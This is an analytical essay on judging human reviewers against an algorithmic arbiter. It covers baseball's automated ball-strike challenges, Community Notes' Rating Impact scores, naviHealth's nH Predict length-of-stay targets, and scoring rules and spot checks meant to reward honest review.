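The buffer's position matters as well as its size. A reader commenting on the FanGraphs article, who cites no league document, writes that the buffer used to lie outside the zone and now straddles its edge. If so, umpires used to be excused for wrongly calling a strike just outside the zone, but not for wrongly calling a ball just inside it, and now they are excused for both. This would remove a reason to call a strike when in doubt. It can't explain the whole trend, though, because accuracy inside the zone had already fallen in each of the three previous seasons.

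### The first season of automated challenges

In 2026 Major League Baseball introduced the automated ball-strike challenge system, or ABS. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the tracking system's verdict is final. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

Over the 2026 regular season, players challenged 10,557 calls and the system overturned 5,686, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%. Players choose which calls to challenge, so these percentages, like those for appeals against platforms' decisions, aren't error rates. The system overturned about 2.3 calls a game. FanGraphs counted 10.9 missed calls a game in 2025. If umpires missed as many in 2026, challenges corrected about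 a fifth of them.

To find out whether the umpires themselves had changed, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, studied 4.1 million called pitches from 2015 to August 24, 2026. They measured every season against the 2026 zone. At each edge of the zone, they estimated the umpires' boundary, the point where a strike and a ball were equally likely to be called, and how sharply calls changed from one to the other around it. A shift in the boundary means that umpires have become more or less inclined to call strikes, while a sharper change means that they have become better at telling close pitches apart.

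The boundary of umpires' called strike zone and their ability to tell close pitches apart had both been changing for years, so the researchers extended the 2015–2025 trends to predict 2026. The boundary was further in than predicted at every edge except the top, as umpires moved toward the tracking system's zone. Their ability to tell close pitches apart was no better than predicted.

Umpires' mistakes changed accordingly. On fastballs of the most common type in the data that were within three inches of the strike zone's edge, umpires wrongly called strikes on 41.9% of pitches outside the zone in 2015–2025 and 25.0% in 2026. They wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches inside the zone in both periods. For changeups, which are slower, the share of pitches inside the zone wrongly called balls rose from 13.3% to 18.1%.

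As in tennis, umpires responded to individual corrections. After the system changed a ball to a strike, they called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Lee and colleagues found no sign of the adjustment at the start of the umpire's next game, although they couldn't rule out a small one. Umpires had tended to give batters with several All-Star selections a smaller zone, and this advantage shrank in 2026. But umpires still called a larger zone at three balls and no strikes than at no balls and two strikes.

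We can't attribute these changes solely to the threat of being overruled, because the league redefined the strike zone in the same season. The new zone is a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, running from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. Umpires would have moved their boundary even if they had only learned the new definition. Lee and colleagues adjust for the difference between the old and new zones, but every umpire came under the new zone and the challenge system at the same time, so there was no comparison group.

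### When the verdict defines the correct answer

The redefinition also changed what counts as an accurate call. UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* explains that the site, which publishes accuracy figures for umpires, counted only near-certain mistakes before 2026 because nobody could say exactly where the strike zone ended. It now grades umpires on the ABS zone with no margin, since it regards the challenge system as "a formal redefinition of what a strike is".

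The site estimated that removing the margin would add 1.5 mistakes per 100 calls and that using the new zone would lower accuracy by about another half a point. The same umpires making the same calls would therefore score about two points lower, which is more than the 1.4 points FanGraphs had expected successful challenges to add to overall accuracy.

Baseball's rules define a strike, so a league can change what counts as one. Once the rules adopt the tracking system's zone, an umpire who calls a larger zone because they think it should be larger is wrong. Unless the system mismeasures the ball's position, a call is accurate exactly when it matches the system's.

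The league still needed human judgment to define the strike zone. Lee and colleagues recount that earlier automated versions stayed closer to the rulebook's three-dimensional zone and produced calls that players found unfamiliar. The league then adjusted the zone based partly on how umpires already called pitches, and it now corrects umpires against that zone.

Hawk-Eye estimates where a tennis ball landed, and its estimate can differ from the actual spot. On clay, the ball leaves a mark that everyone can inspect. Lars Graf, a senior official on the men's tour, explained that the tour had decided against using Hawk-Eye on clay because its verdict might differ from the mark the umpire was pointing at. The ball leaves no such mark on other surfaces, so treating Hawk-Eye's verdict as the truth causes fewer arguments there.

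Most judgments also concern something that the arbiter's verdict can't make true by definition, and few arbiters are as accurate as Hawk-Eye. Suppose the platform in the running example declared that "violating" means whatever its arbiter flags. On blind-spot posts, the arbiter's accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 100% and an honest reviewer's would fall from 80% to 60.5%, though neither had changed any answers. The arbiter would still pass 60% of the posts that break the platform's original rules, so the people those posts target would be no better protected.

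## Community Notes raters and insurance case managers judged by an algorithm

Nothing measures whether a note under a post is helpful or how many days a stroke patient needs in a nursing home, but two organisations have judged people by how well their work matched an algorithm's answer to such questions. Community Notes computes a verdict from its contributors' ratings, then scores the contributors against it. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, set its case managers a target for the difference between the length of patients' nursing-home stays and a predictive model's forecasts.

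### How Community Notes reaches a verdict

Contributors write short notes that add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. A majority vote wouldn't ensure agreement across points of view, because the larger camp could outvote the smaller one.

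Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the formula that X uses instead. It converts the three ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and models the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = μ + h(u) + i(n) + f(u) × g(n)

- μ is the general level of all ratings.
- h(u) is the rater's generosity, meaning her tendency to call notes helpful whatever they contain.
- i(n), the note intercept, is how helpful raters find the note after allowing for the other terms.
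- f(u) and g(n) place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. The note's intercept then determines the verdict. A note with an intercept of at least 0.4 gets the status "Helpful", and X shows it under the post. A note with an intercept below −0.05 gets the status "Not Helpful". A note in between gets neither status and stays hidden.

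Suppose μ is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous, with h = 0. Four in five raters belong to one camp, with f = 0.5, and the rest belong to the other, with f = −0.5. A partisan note with g = 0.8 and an intercept of 0.35 gets an average rating of 0.95 from the larger camp and 0.15 from the smaller, or 0.79 overall. A neutral note with g = 0 and an intercept of 0.45 gets an average of 0.65 from both camps. X would show the neutral note and hide the partisan one, even though the partisan note has the higher overall average.

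### How Rating Impact scores the raters

In September 2022 Twitter (now X) gave each contributor a Rating Impact score, which rises when their rating agrees with the status a note eventually reaches and falls when it disagrees. New contributors must reach a minimum score before they can write notes. Writers also have a Writing Impact score, and they can no longer submit new notes if at least three of their latest five end up "Not Helpful". A May 2026 paper by Alimohammadi and colleagues describes these rules as still in force, based on X's guide as of August 2025.

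A rating can change the score only if the note reaches one of the two statuses. Social Media Today reported that Twitter advised contributors who wanted more impact to look for notes that still needed ratings. Contributors have to predict the verdict on those notes, but they can see how similar notes fared, and X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings.

Suppose a Community Notes contributor gains one point when her rating matches a note's final status and loses one when it doesn't. If she holds a minority viewpoint, she might expect her honest ratings to match 40% of the time on controversial notes that reach a status. She would then lose an average of 0.2 points per honest rating, and would gain 0.2 by giving the opposite rating. Unlike an umpire, she can also skip those notes. If her honest ratings of uncontroversial notes match 80% of the time, she gains an average of 0.6 points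 from each, so she can raise her score fastest by avoiding the subjects on which she disagrees with most people.

### What changed after September 2022

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for both responses in X's public data from June 2022 to May 2023. X doesn't publish the intercepts and viewpoint positions, so they recovered them by running X's open-source code on all the ratings up to each week. They used October 1, 2022 as the dividing line.

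| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between rater-note alignment and ratings, 1,202 users | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Notes that ended up "Helpful", controversial topics | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Notes that ended up "Helpful", other topics | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Average squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

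Some minority raters moved closer to the center of the scale, and others crossed to the majority side. The average distance from the center among raters on the minority side fell from 0.522 to 0.413, although the margins of error overlap widely.

The correlation comes from a fixed group of 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the dividing line. Alignment is the product f × g. Before October, these people mostly rated notes from their own side helpful and notes from the other side unhelpful, so alignment predicted their ratings well, but it predicted them much less well afterwards. Randomly shuffling the ratings between the two periods rarely produced so large a fall in the correlation (p = 0.004).

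On controversial topics such as national politics and public health, more notes reached "Helpful" status than before, but the increase was smaller than on other topics. In the first 12 weeks, the gap between the two groups of topics widened by 8.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 16.1). Controversial topics' share of newly noted posts fell by 3.4 points. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 points relative to other raters, as we would expect if they were skipping these notes to protect their scores.

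The topic figures depend on a rough classification. The program that sorted notes by subject left 64% of them without a topic. The researchers also tried two language-model classifiers, and all three methods agreed on only 11% of the notes that each could classify. The researchers got similar results when they instead called a note controversial if it lay far from the center of the viewpoint scale.

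### A model of the conforming rater

The paper explains these changes with a model in which a contributor dislikes departing from her private signal and also dislikes departing from the consensus she expects. Both costs grow with the square of the distance. Her best report is then a weighted average:

report = ρ × private signal + (1 − ρ) × expected consensus

The weight ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers assume it is lower on more controversial notes. If a rater's private signal is 0.2, she expects a consensus of 0.7 and ρ is 0.6, she reports 0.4. The reviewer of damaged cars compromised in the same way when she cared about both the true cost and matching the arbiter. Prendergast's workers would too if they cared somewhat about the truth.

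The paper proves that if everyone reports her private signal, the algorithm's estimates of the note intercepts approach the true values as the number of raters and notes grows. If people instead conform to the consensus they expect, at least one estimate settles on a wrong value. Collecting more ratings doesn't correct it, because the new ratings lean toward the same expected consensus.

Conformity also makes the minority look smaller than it is. In the model, a rater's estimated position is a weighted average of her true position and a constant on the majority side. Suppose the majority side is positive, the constant is 0.5 and her true position gets 80% of the weight. A rater whose true position is −0.1 then has an estimated position of 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, and the algorithm counts her with the majority.

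The model shows what conformity would do to the verdicts. It can't confirm that contributors conformed, because it assumes that they did.

### Did Rating Impact cause the changes?

The study compares periods with and without Rating Impact, rather than assigning some contributors to it and others to a version without it, and the periods differed in several other ways. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the platform relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time. In October 2022 Twitter also began showing notes to all users in the United States, and Elon Musk bought the company at the end of that month.

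The relaxed definition could explain the widening gap between topics even if no rater changed her behavior. Lowering the threshold makes notes that were just below it count as "Helpful". If about 14% of uncontroversial notes fell between the old and new thresholds, but only 6.5% of controversial notes did, the "Helpful" shares would have risen about as much as they did. We might expect such a difference because notes that divide raters tend to have lower intercepts. The relaxed definition can't explain why minority raters spent less of their time on controversial notes, but a change in the news or in the available notes might.

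The policy's date is also less clear than a single dividing line suggests. In late December, Weatherbed (2022), in *Twitter won't let you write your own Community Notes right away*, was still reporting as news that people would have to earn Rating Impact before writing notes. The data behind the drop in correlation end on January 1. If many contributors learned of the requirement only in December, most of the drop came before they had a reason to respond to it.

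The researchers compared contributors who were active before October with those who joined between October and January, to separate changes in behavior from changes in who was contributing. The share on the minority side fell from 31.4% to 24.8% over the following months in the earlier group, but barely moved among newcomers, from 50.3% to 49.5%. The researchers interpret this as the earlier group becoming more strategic after experiencing the policy change.

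But the newcomers had the stronger reason to conform, because they still had to earn the right to write notes, and about half of them were on the minority side throughout. They may have conformed from their first rating, in which case no shift would show, or they may have started with more strongly minority views. We can't tell which from this comparison. The result also depends on the version of the algorithm. With code from X's May 2025 release, the earlier group's fall was 3.0 points instead of 6.6. And because every position on the scale is relative to everyone else's, new raters can shift the positions of existing raters who haven't changed how they rate.

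Conformity does not easily explain the rise in prediction errors. The part of the expected consensus that all raters share goes into the note intercept, so the formula can still fit it. A report that gives 70% of the weight to the private signal carries only 49% of the random variance in that signal. At that weight, the total random variance would double only if contributors' guesses about the consensus had about 17 times the variance of their private signals. In the data, the average squared error for ratings in the same week more than doubled. Conformity that varies from note to note would add some error, because the formula does not account for it, but new raters and new subjects are a simpler explanation for an increase this large.

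Even if raters did move toward the verdict, they weren't necessarily conforming in the sense of answering against their own beliefs. Rating Impact shows contributors which of their ratings matched the verdict, so they can learn what other people find helpful. The formula also discounts support that comes from one side, so a contributor who wanted to match the verdict would move toward what both camps accept, not toward the majority's opinion. Minority raters who moved to the center fit this better than those who crossed over, and majority raters would also have had some reason to move to the center.

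The study therefore shows that ratings changed in late 2022, and that some of the changes match what a reward for agreement would produce. It is weak evidence that the reward caused those changes.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a different way to decide how much each rater's ratings count. The algorithm would first fit the formula as it does now. It would then average the squares of each rater's residuals, the differences between her actual ratings and the ones the formula predicts, and fit the formula again, weighting each rater by one divided by that average. If one rater's residuals are typically 0.1 and another's 0.5, the averages are 0.01 and 0.25, and the first rater counts 25 times as much.

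This wouldn't penalise a rater for having a minority viewpoint. If she reliably dislikes notes from the other side, the formula predicts her dislike and her residuals stay small.

The researchers tested the method on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. The average size of the error was 5.7% lower than with the ordinary algorithm, and the median was 28.0% lower. The larger fall in the median suggests that the method improved predictions that were already fairly close more than those that were far off. Both figures measure how well the method predicts ratings, not whether it picks out more accurate or more useful notes.

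A stable rater may be consistently wrong, or may be stable because she isn't reading the notes. If a rater marks every note "Helpful", then once the formula accounts for this habit, her residuals reflect only how much the notes' intercepts differ from one another. If those intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.2, her average squared residual would be about 0.04. The paper reports an average of 0.106 across all ratings after October 2022, so she would get more than two and a half times the weight of a rater at that average.

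The method would also give less weight to some of the people a requester most needs. Suppose a doctor's ratings differ from their predicted values by 0.1 on nine notes in ten and by 0.8 on the tenth, a medical note that both camps misjudge. That one note raises her average squared residual from 0.01 to 0.073, and her ratings lose 86% of their weight. The formula allows for disagreement along only one scale of viewpoint, so it treats expert disagreement outside that scale as noise.

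If contributors knew about the rule, they might also try to be predictable by always rating as their camp would. The paper's proof that these weights give the most precise estimates assumes that everyone reports honestly, and it does not address how the rule would change people's incentives. A platform using the rule would still need to give people some other reason to rate honestly.

### The length-of-stay target at naviHealth

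Contributors who disagree with Community Notes risk losing the right to write notes, and former naviHealth case managers said they risked losing their jobs. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum division bought in 2020, manages patients' care after they leave hospital. It does this for UnitedHealth's plans and for other insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the American government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Ross and Herman (2023) investigated the company for the health news outlet STAT, using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

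naviHealth's arbiter was a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, and estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager enters the details and sees the estimate. She then follows the patient's progress and decides whether to press for more care or to recommend that the insurer stop paying. A physician employed by the company makes the final decision.

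The documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had estimated. In 2023 it narrowed this to less than 1%. The target applied to the total days for all of a case manager's patients, so short stays could offset long ones. The 2023 total included patients who left early because they went home or soon returned to hospital, so a patient whose condition got worse could help a case manager meet the target.

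One case manager had 27 patients when Ross and Herman visited, and the program estimated 17 days for one of them. If all 27 had the same estimate, the 1% target would have left fewer than five spare days in total. A nursing-home association told a Senate investigation that the program had predicted discharge after 13.2 days for a patient who was prescribed another 16 days of intravenous medicine. Covering those 16 days would have taken more than three times the spare days available for all 27 patients.

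A case manager could miss such a target by bad luck. Suppose the estimates were right on average, but the lengths of stay patients needed varied around them with a standard deviation of eight days. With 27 patients at a time and 17-day stays, she would handle about 580 patients a year. If every patient stayed exactly as long as needed, she would exceed the 3% target in about 6% of years and the 1% target in about 30%. She would exceed both more often if her patients were sicker than the program allowed for. She could reduce the total days only by ending some stays before the patients were ready.

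This is a cruder incentive than payment for agreement. The company counted the days patients actually stayed, rather than comparing case managers' own estimates with the program's, so a case manager did better by making the prediction come true. One former employee told Ross and Herman that the tool had gone from anticipating a stay to "you'd better make it happen". The count is also weak evidence of whether the predictions were any good. If the insurer stops paying on the predicted day and the patient goes home, the prediction will look accurate whatever the patient needed.

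### How far the evidence goes

The documents establish that the target existed, and the company didn't dispute that. Its effect on decisions is less certain. Ross and Herman's account rests mainly on three former case managers, two of them anonymous. The two anonymous managers said that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. The third, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. A staff presentation showed that the case managers it covered met the target early in 2023 but went over it in the summer, so they didn't follow the estimates exactly.

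UnitedHealth said it is false that naviHealth uses a tool to deny care or gives employees an incentive to do so. It said that medical directors decide whether to deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was one of several performance measures, that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it, and that the company didn't apply it to individual patients or use it alone to judge an employee.

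A physician's final decision is a safeguard only if the physician learns what the case manager thinks. STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023) points out that the physicians were reviewing recommendations from case managers subject to the 1% target. If a case manager never asks for an extension, the physician has none to approve. Internal messages from 2021, before the 3% target, show that physicians also cut off payment for some patients even though case managers had clearly recorded that those patients weren't ready to leave. A supervisor told staff that one physician wasn't necessarily reading everything they wrote. The company said it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

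The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay but can't end care on the prediction alone. That rule governs the stated basis for the decision, but it doesn't stop an employer from judging the person who prepares the case by how closely her patients' stays match the predictions.

### The lawsuits

Families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies used nH Predict to end or refuse care without reasonable standards for evaluating individual claims. The original complaint alleged that the program had a 90% error rate, which news reports have often repeated. The plaintiffs calculated that figure from the share of payment denials reversed on appeal, but that share isn't an error rate, as with appeals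 against platforms' decisions. They also alleged that only 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and about 1.8 reversals.

The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let two go forward, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and limited the contract claims to the promises in the insurer's coverage documents. In those documents, the insurer said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The case therefore depends on who or what made the decisions, and the plaintiffs could win without showing that the program was inaccurate.

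The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The order covers records back to November 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after the company began using nH Predict. It cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Comparing denial rates before and after doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, and the court deferred the question of whether the program makes coverage decisions.

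Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. These dates may change because a September 1 *Scheduling Order* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and told the parties to propose changes to the others. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar class action, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*.

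## First safeguards: answers before the verdict, probabilities and spot checks

naviHealth's case managers saw the program's estimate before they had followed a patient's progress, so their records can't show what they would have recommended without it. A requester can avoid this by recording the reviewer's answer, then showing her the verdict, then letting her submit a revised answer. The initial answer gives him a judgment that this verdict didn't influence, and the revised one shows him what she made of it.

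### Answering before the verdict

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw a program's verdicts together with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer before they saw the verdicts and could then revise it.

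When the program flagged a finding, people who saw its verdict at once agreed with it in 71% of their answers, compared with 65% for people who answered first. Answering first reduced agreement whether the program was right or wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, people who answered first were right more often than the other group when the program was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). With so few participants, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance, and earlier experiments with non-experts had mixed results.

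Answering first didn't take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first found the program less useful and revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that had conflicted with the program's. Since the program was more accurate than the radiologists, they probably missed some corrections.

This reluctance matters less if the requester himself combines the reviewer's initial answer with the verdict. In the running example, he can use them to estimate how likely a post is to violate the rules, so he needs her revised answer only for what she notices on a second look, such as a slur she had missed. A supervisor who counted revisions as mistakes would discourage her from reporting even that.

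Asking for an answer before the verdict doesn't by itself give the rater a reason to examine the post. If only the revised answer earns money, she can enter anything at first, wait for the verdict and copy it. The initial answer therefore needs its own payment. That payment shouldn't depend on matching the verdict, because she would then do best to call every post in the arbiter's blind spot fine.

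She may also guess a verdict she hasn't seen. On blind-spot posts the verdict is "fine" 77.5% of the time, and a reviewer who sees the verdict after every answer will soon learn this. The platform could withhold the verdicts until she finishes a batch, but by then she may have forgotten the details she needs to revise her answers well.

Even when the verdict is hidden, a reviewer can still run a program similar to the arbiter. The platform can look for signs of this in her initial answers. On ordinary posts, an honest reviewer in the running example matches 74% of verdicts, and even one who never made a mistake would match only 90%. A reviewer who matches 95% over several hundred posts is therefore probably getting her answers from the arbiter or a very similar program. But this test would miss a program that was right 90% of the time and made different mistakes from the arbiter, because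 it would match 82% of verdicts, the same as an honest reviewer of that accuracy. And if the same posts are hard for people and programs, honest reviewers will match more often than these figures suggest.

### What a yes-or-no answer loses

A reviewer who has seen the verdict "violating" on an ordinary post gives the same yes-or-no answer whether she puts the probability of a violation at 97% or 69%, so the platform learns nothing from her review.

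This loss matters whenever the platform needs to be more than 50% sure before it acts. Suppose that wrongly removing a fine post does three times as much harm as leaving a violating one up, so the platform should remove a post only if it is more than 75% likely to be violating. Of 1,000 ordinary posts, the arbiter flags 450 violating ones and 50 fine ones. If the platform removes all 500, the 50 wrong removals do as much harm as 150 missed violations. If it has the reviewer's probabilities, it can leave up the 130 flagged posts she considers 69% likely to be violating. It then misses 90 violations but makes only 10 wrong removals. That does as much harm as 120 missed violations, a fifth less than removing all 500.

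In the running example, a yes-or-no answer recorded before the verdict would allow the same improvement, because the reviewer's signal has only two values. But real reviewers are surer of some posts than others. Suppose she is right 95% of the time on half of the posts and 65% on the rest, which still averages 80%, and she knows which posts are which. When the verdict is "violating" and she thinks the post is fine, the chance that it is violating is 32% if she was sure and 83% if she wasn't. With only her yes-or-no answer, the platform would estimate 69% in both cases, as before. With her probabilities, it can overrule the arbiter when she is sure and disagrees, which raises accuracy on ordinary posts from 90% to 92.5%.

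Hanson (2003) notes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that people often hesitate to state their confidence as a probability, so those who collect these judgments may offer a standard menu of words instead.

### Paying for improvement on the arbiter's forecast

A reviewer who states a probability should earn more for adding to what the arbiter already provides than for repeating it. Hanson's *market scoring rule*, which he designed for groups of forecasters, makes this possible. The rule keeps a current probability that anyone may replace. Once the truth is known, each person who replaced it receives

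payment = score of the new probability − score of the probability it replaced

The platform can pay a reviewer the difference between her score and the score of the arbiter's forecast, which is the chance that a post is violating given the verdict alone. For an ordinary post with the verdict "violating", the forecast is 90%, and a reviewer who also reports 90% earns nothing. Her report can't change the forecast's score, so under a proper scoring rule she expects to earn the most by stating her true probability.

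Under the quadratic rule, her expected payment is the square of the distance between the arbiter's forecast and her own belief. If she sees no violation in that ordinary post and moves the forecast from 90% to 69.2%, she expects to earn 0.043 points. The table shows how many points she gains on average by looking at a post, for each verdict.

| Post | Verdict | Arbiter's forecast | Her belief if she sees a violation | Her belief if she doesn't | Average points from looking |
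|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | violating | 90% | 97.3% | 69.2% | 0.015 |
| ordinary | fine | 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 0.015 |
| blind spot | violating | 88.9% | 97.0% | 66.7% | 0.018 |
| blind spot | fine | 38.7% | 71.6% | 13.6% | 0.083 |

Reviewers gain the most from examining a post where the arbiter is weakest. If examining a post takes effort worth 10 cents to the reviewer, the platform must pay more than $1.47 per point to make it worthwhile on blind-spot posts and more than $6.60 on ordinary ones.

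These figures assume that the platform already knows about the blind spot. If it doesn't, it will give a blind-spot post with the verdict "fine" the same starting forecast, 10%, as an ordinary post with that verdict. A reviewer who recognises the class can earn an average of 0.082 points by raising the forecast to 38.7%, and twice that by looking as well. Payment for improvement therefore gives reviewers who know the arbiter's errors the strongest reason to reveal them, whereas payment for agreement gave them the strongest reason to hide them.

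The main drawback is that the payment can be negative. If the reviewer lowers the forecast from 90% to 69.2% and the post turns out to violate the rules, she loses 0.085 points, or 56 cents at $6.60 per point. If the post is fine, she gains 0.331 points, or $2.18. Hanson requires participants to show that they can cover their largest possible loss, for example with a deposit. An employer could pay a fixed fee per post and deduct losses from it. Either way, a reviewer who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to the arbiter's forecast than her own estimate is, because repeating the forecast is the only choice with no risk.

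Several reviewers can review the same post in turn, each starting from the last probability. Each reviewer earns their own score minus the previous reviewer's, so the requester's total cost depends only on the arbiter's forecast and the final probability. For an ordinary post, the expected total can't exceed 0.09 points, however many reviewers take part. Hanson (2007) summarises this in the abstract of *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* as groups costing no more than individuals.

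On ordinary posts, a different scoring rule can give the reviewer a stronger reason to look. Wu and Hartline describe a *V-shaped* rule, which Li and colleagues developed in 2022 for people who choose between making an effort and repeating the prior. The reviewer says only whether her belief is above or below the prior, and the rule pays most for a surprising answer that proves correct. Suppose the prior is the arbiter's 90% chance that the post is violating. "Below" could earn 1 point if the post is fine and 0.44 if it is violating, while "above" could earn 0 and 0.56. Without looking, she expects half a point for either answer. Looking adds an average of 0.06 points, four times as much as under the quadratic rule. The requester learns which side of 90% her belief is on but not how sure she is. That is enough to recover her signal in this example.

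### How large a spot-check bonus must be

All these payments depend on knowing the truth. Hanson assumes that someone can eventually verify the outcome, but a moderation platform would have to pay experts to do so. It can limit this expense with *spot checks*, comparing only a sample of the reviewer's answers with answers it trusts.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, analyse a simple form of spot checking for students who grade each other's work. With a fixed probability, a teaching assistant also grades the work, and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the student receives a constant reward. They had used a system like this in a large class over three years. Unlike in peer prediction, students don't need to guess what their classmates will do. Gao and colleagues argue that peer prediction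 needs at least as many checks, although *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) criticises an assumption behind that comparison.

Suppose the platform pays a bonus for each checked answer that is correct. The reviewer gains by examining the post only if

check rate × bonus × gain in accuracy from examining > cost of examining

Examining a post again costs her 10 cents. On blind-spot posts, her answer is right 67.5% of the time if she copies the verdict and 82% of the time if she combines it with an examination, a gain of 14.5 points. If the platform checks 5% of answers, the bonus must exceed 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.145), or about $13.79, to outweigh the cost of examining.

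| Posts | Right without examining | Right after examining | Bonus needed at 5% checked | Bonus needed at 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blind spot, verdict visible | 67.5% | 82% | $13.79 | $3.45 |
| ordinary, verdict visible | 90% | 90% | none works | none works |
| either, verdict hidden | 50% | 80% | $6.67 | $1.67 |

Hiding the verdict halves the bonus needed on blind-spot posts and makes a bonus workable on ordinary ones, but only if the reviewer can't consult a similar program. If she can, the rows for a visible verdict apply instead.

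Checking fewer answers doesn't reduce what the platform pays in bonuses. On blind-spot posts with a visible verdict, a reviewer who examines every post earns an average of about 57 cents per post at either check rate. The platform spends less on experts, but the reviewer's income becomes less predictable. Over 100 posts, she expects about $57 in bonuses, with a standard deviation of $27 at a 5% check rate and $13 at 20%. A reviewer who only copied the verdict would expect about $47. Luck can easily outweigh that difference of about $10, so a reviewer who dislikes risk may need more than the minimum bonus to work carefully.

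The calculation also assumes that she can recognise a blind-spot post before doing the work. If she can't, and one post in ten is in the blind spot, she has no reason to examine it, because the best answer is the verdict whatever she sees. Her examination could change her answer only if she thought there was at least a 26% chance that the post was in the blind spot.

### Making examination pay on ordinary posts

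The bonus fails on ordinary posts because the reviewer's signal is never strong enough to overturn the verdict. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of a free signal that is always right. No amount of checking would then make people examine the item, and the requester wouldn't want them to. But the arbiter in the running example is wrong on one ordinary post in ten, so the reviewer's information is still useful to the platform.

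The platform can get this information by paying more for a correct answer that goes against the verdict. When the verdict is "violating" and the reviewer sees no violation, there is a 30.8% chance that the post is fine. Overriding therefore pays better on average than agreeing if a correct override earns more than 2.25 times as much as a correct agreement. But if the ratio between the two payments is too high, she will override verdicts that she believes. As the ratio rises, this happens first on blind-spot posts that look fine to her and have the verdict "fine", where she would answer "violating" if the ratio were above about 6.3.

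If a correct override pays four times as much as a correct agreement, the reviewer's best-paid answer matches her own signal on every kind of post in the running example, even though she can see the verdict. At a 5% check rate, the platform would have to pay more than $14.29 for a correct agreement, and so more than $57.14 for a correct override, to make examining ordinary posts worth her while. Employers who penalise wrong overrides more heavily than wrong agreements instead push reviewers towards agreeing with the verdict.

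These bonuses are large because an examination adds little to an arbiter that is right 90% of the time. Hiding the verdict is much cheaper where it is practical.

### Choosing which answers to check

Since experts' time is expensive, a requester may check only the posts on which the reviewer and the verdict disagree. If he accepts every unchecked answer and pays for it as though it were correct, the reviewer always receives the full payment when she copies the verdict and risks losing it when she disagrees. She therefore never overrides the verdict, however sure she is.

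This policy also hides the arbiter's mistakes. On 1,000 blind-spot posts, the arbiter makes 325 errors. If the reviewer copies every verdict, the requester has no disagreements to check and finds none of these errors. If she answers honestly before seeing the verdict, she disagrees with the arbiter on 395 posts, and the checks find 260 of the errors. They miss 60 violations that she and the arbiter both passed and 5 posts with no violation that both flagged.

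If unchecked answers earn no bonus, checking only disagreements has the opposite effect. The reviewer does best to contradict every verdict, even those she thinks are right, because an override earns a bonus if it is checked and correct, while agreeing never earns one.

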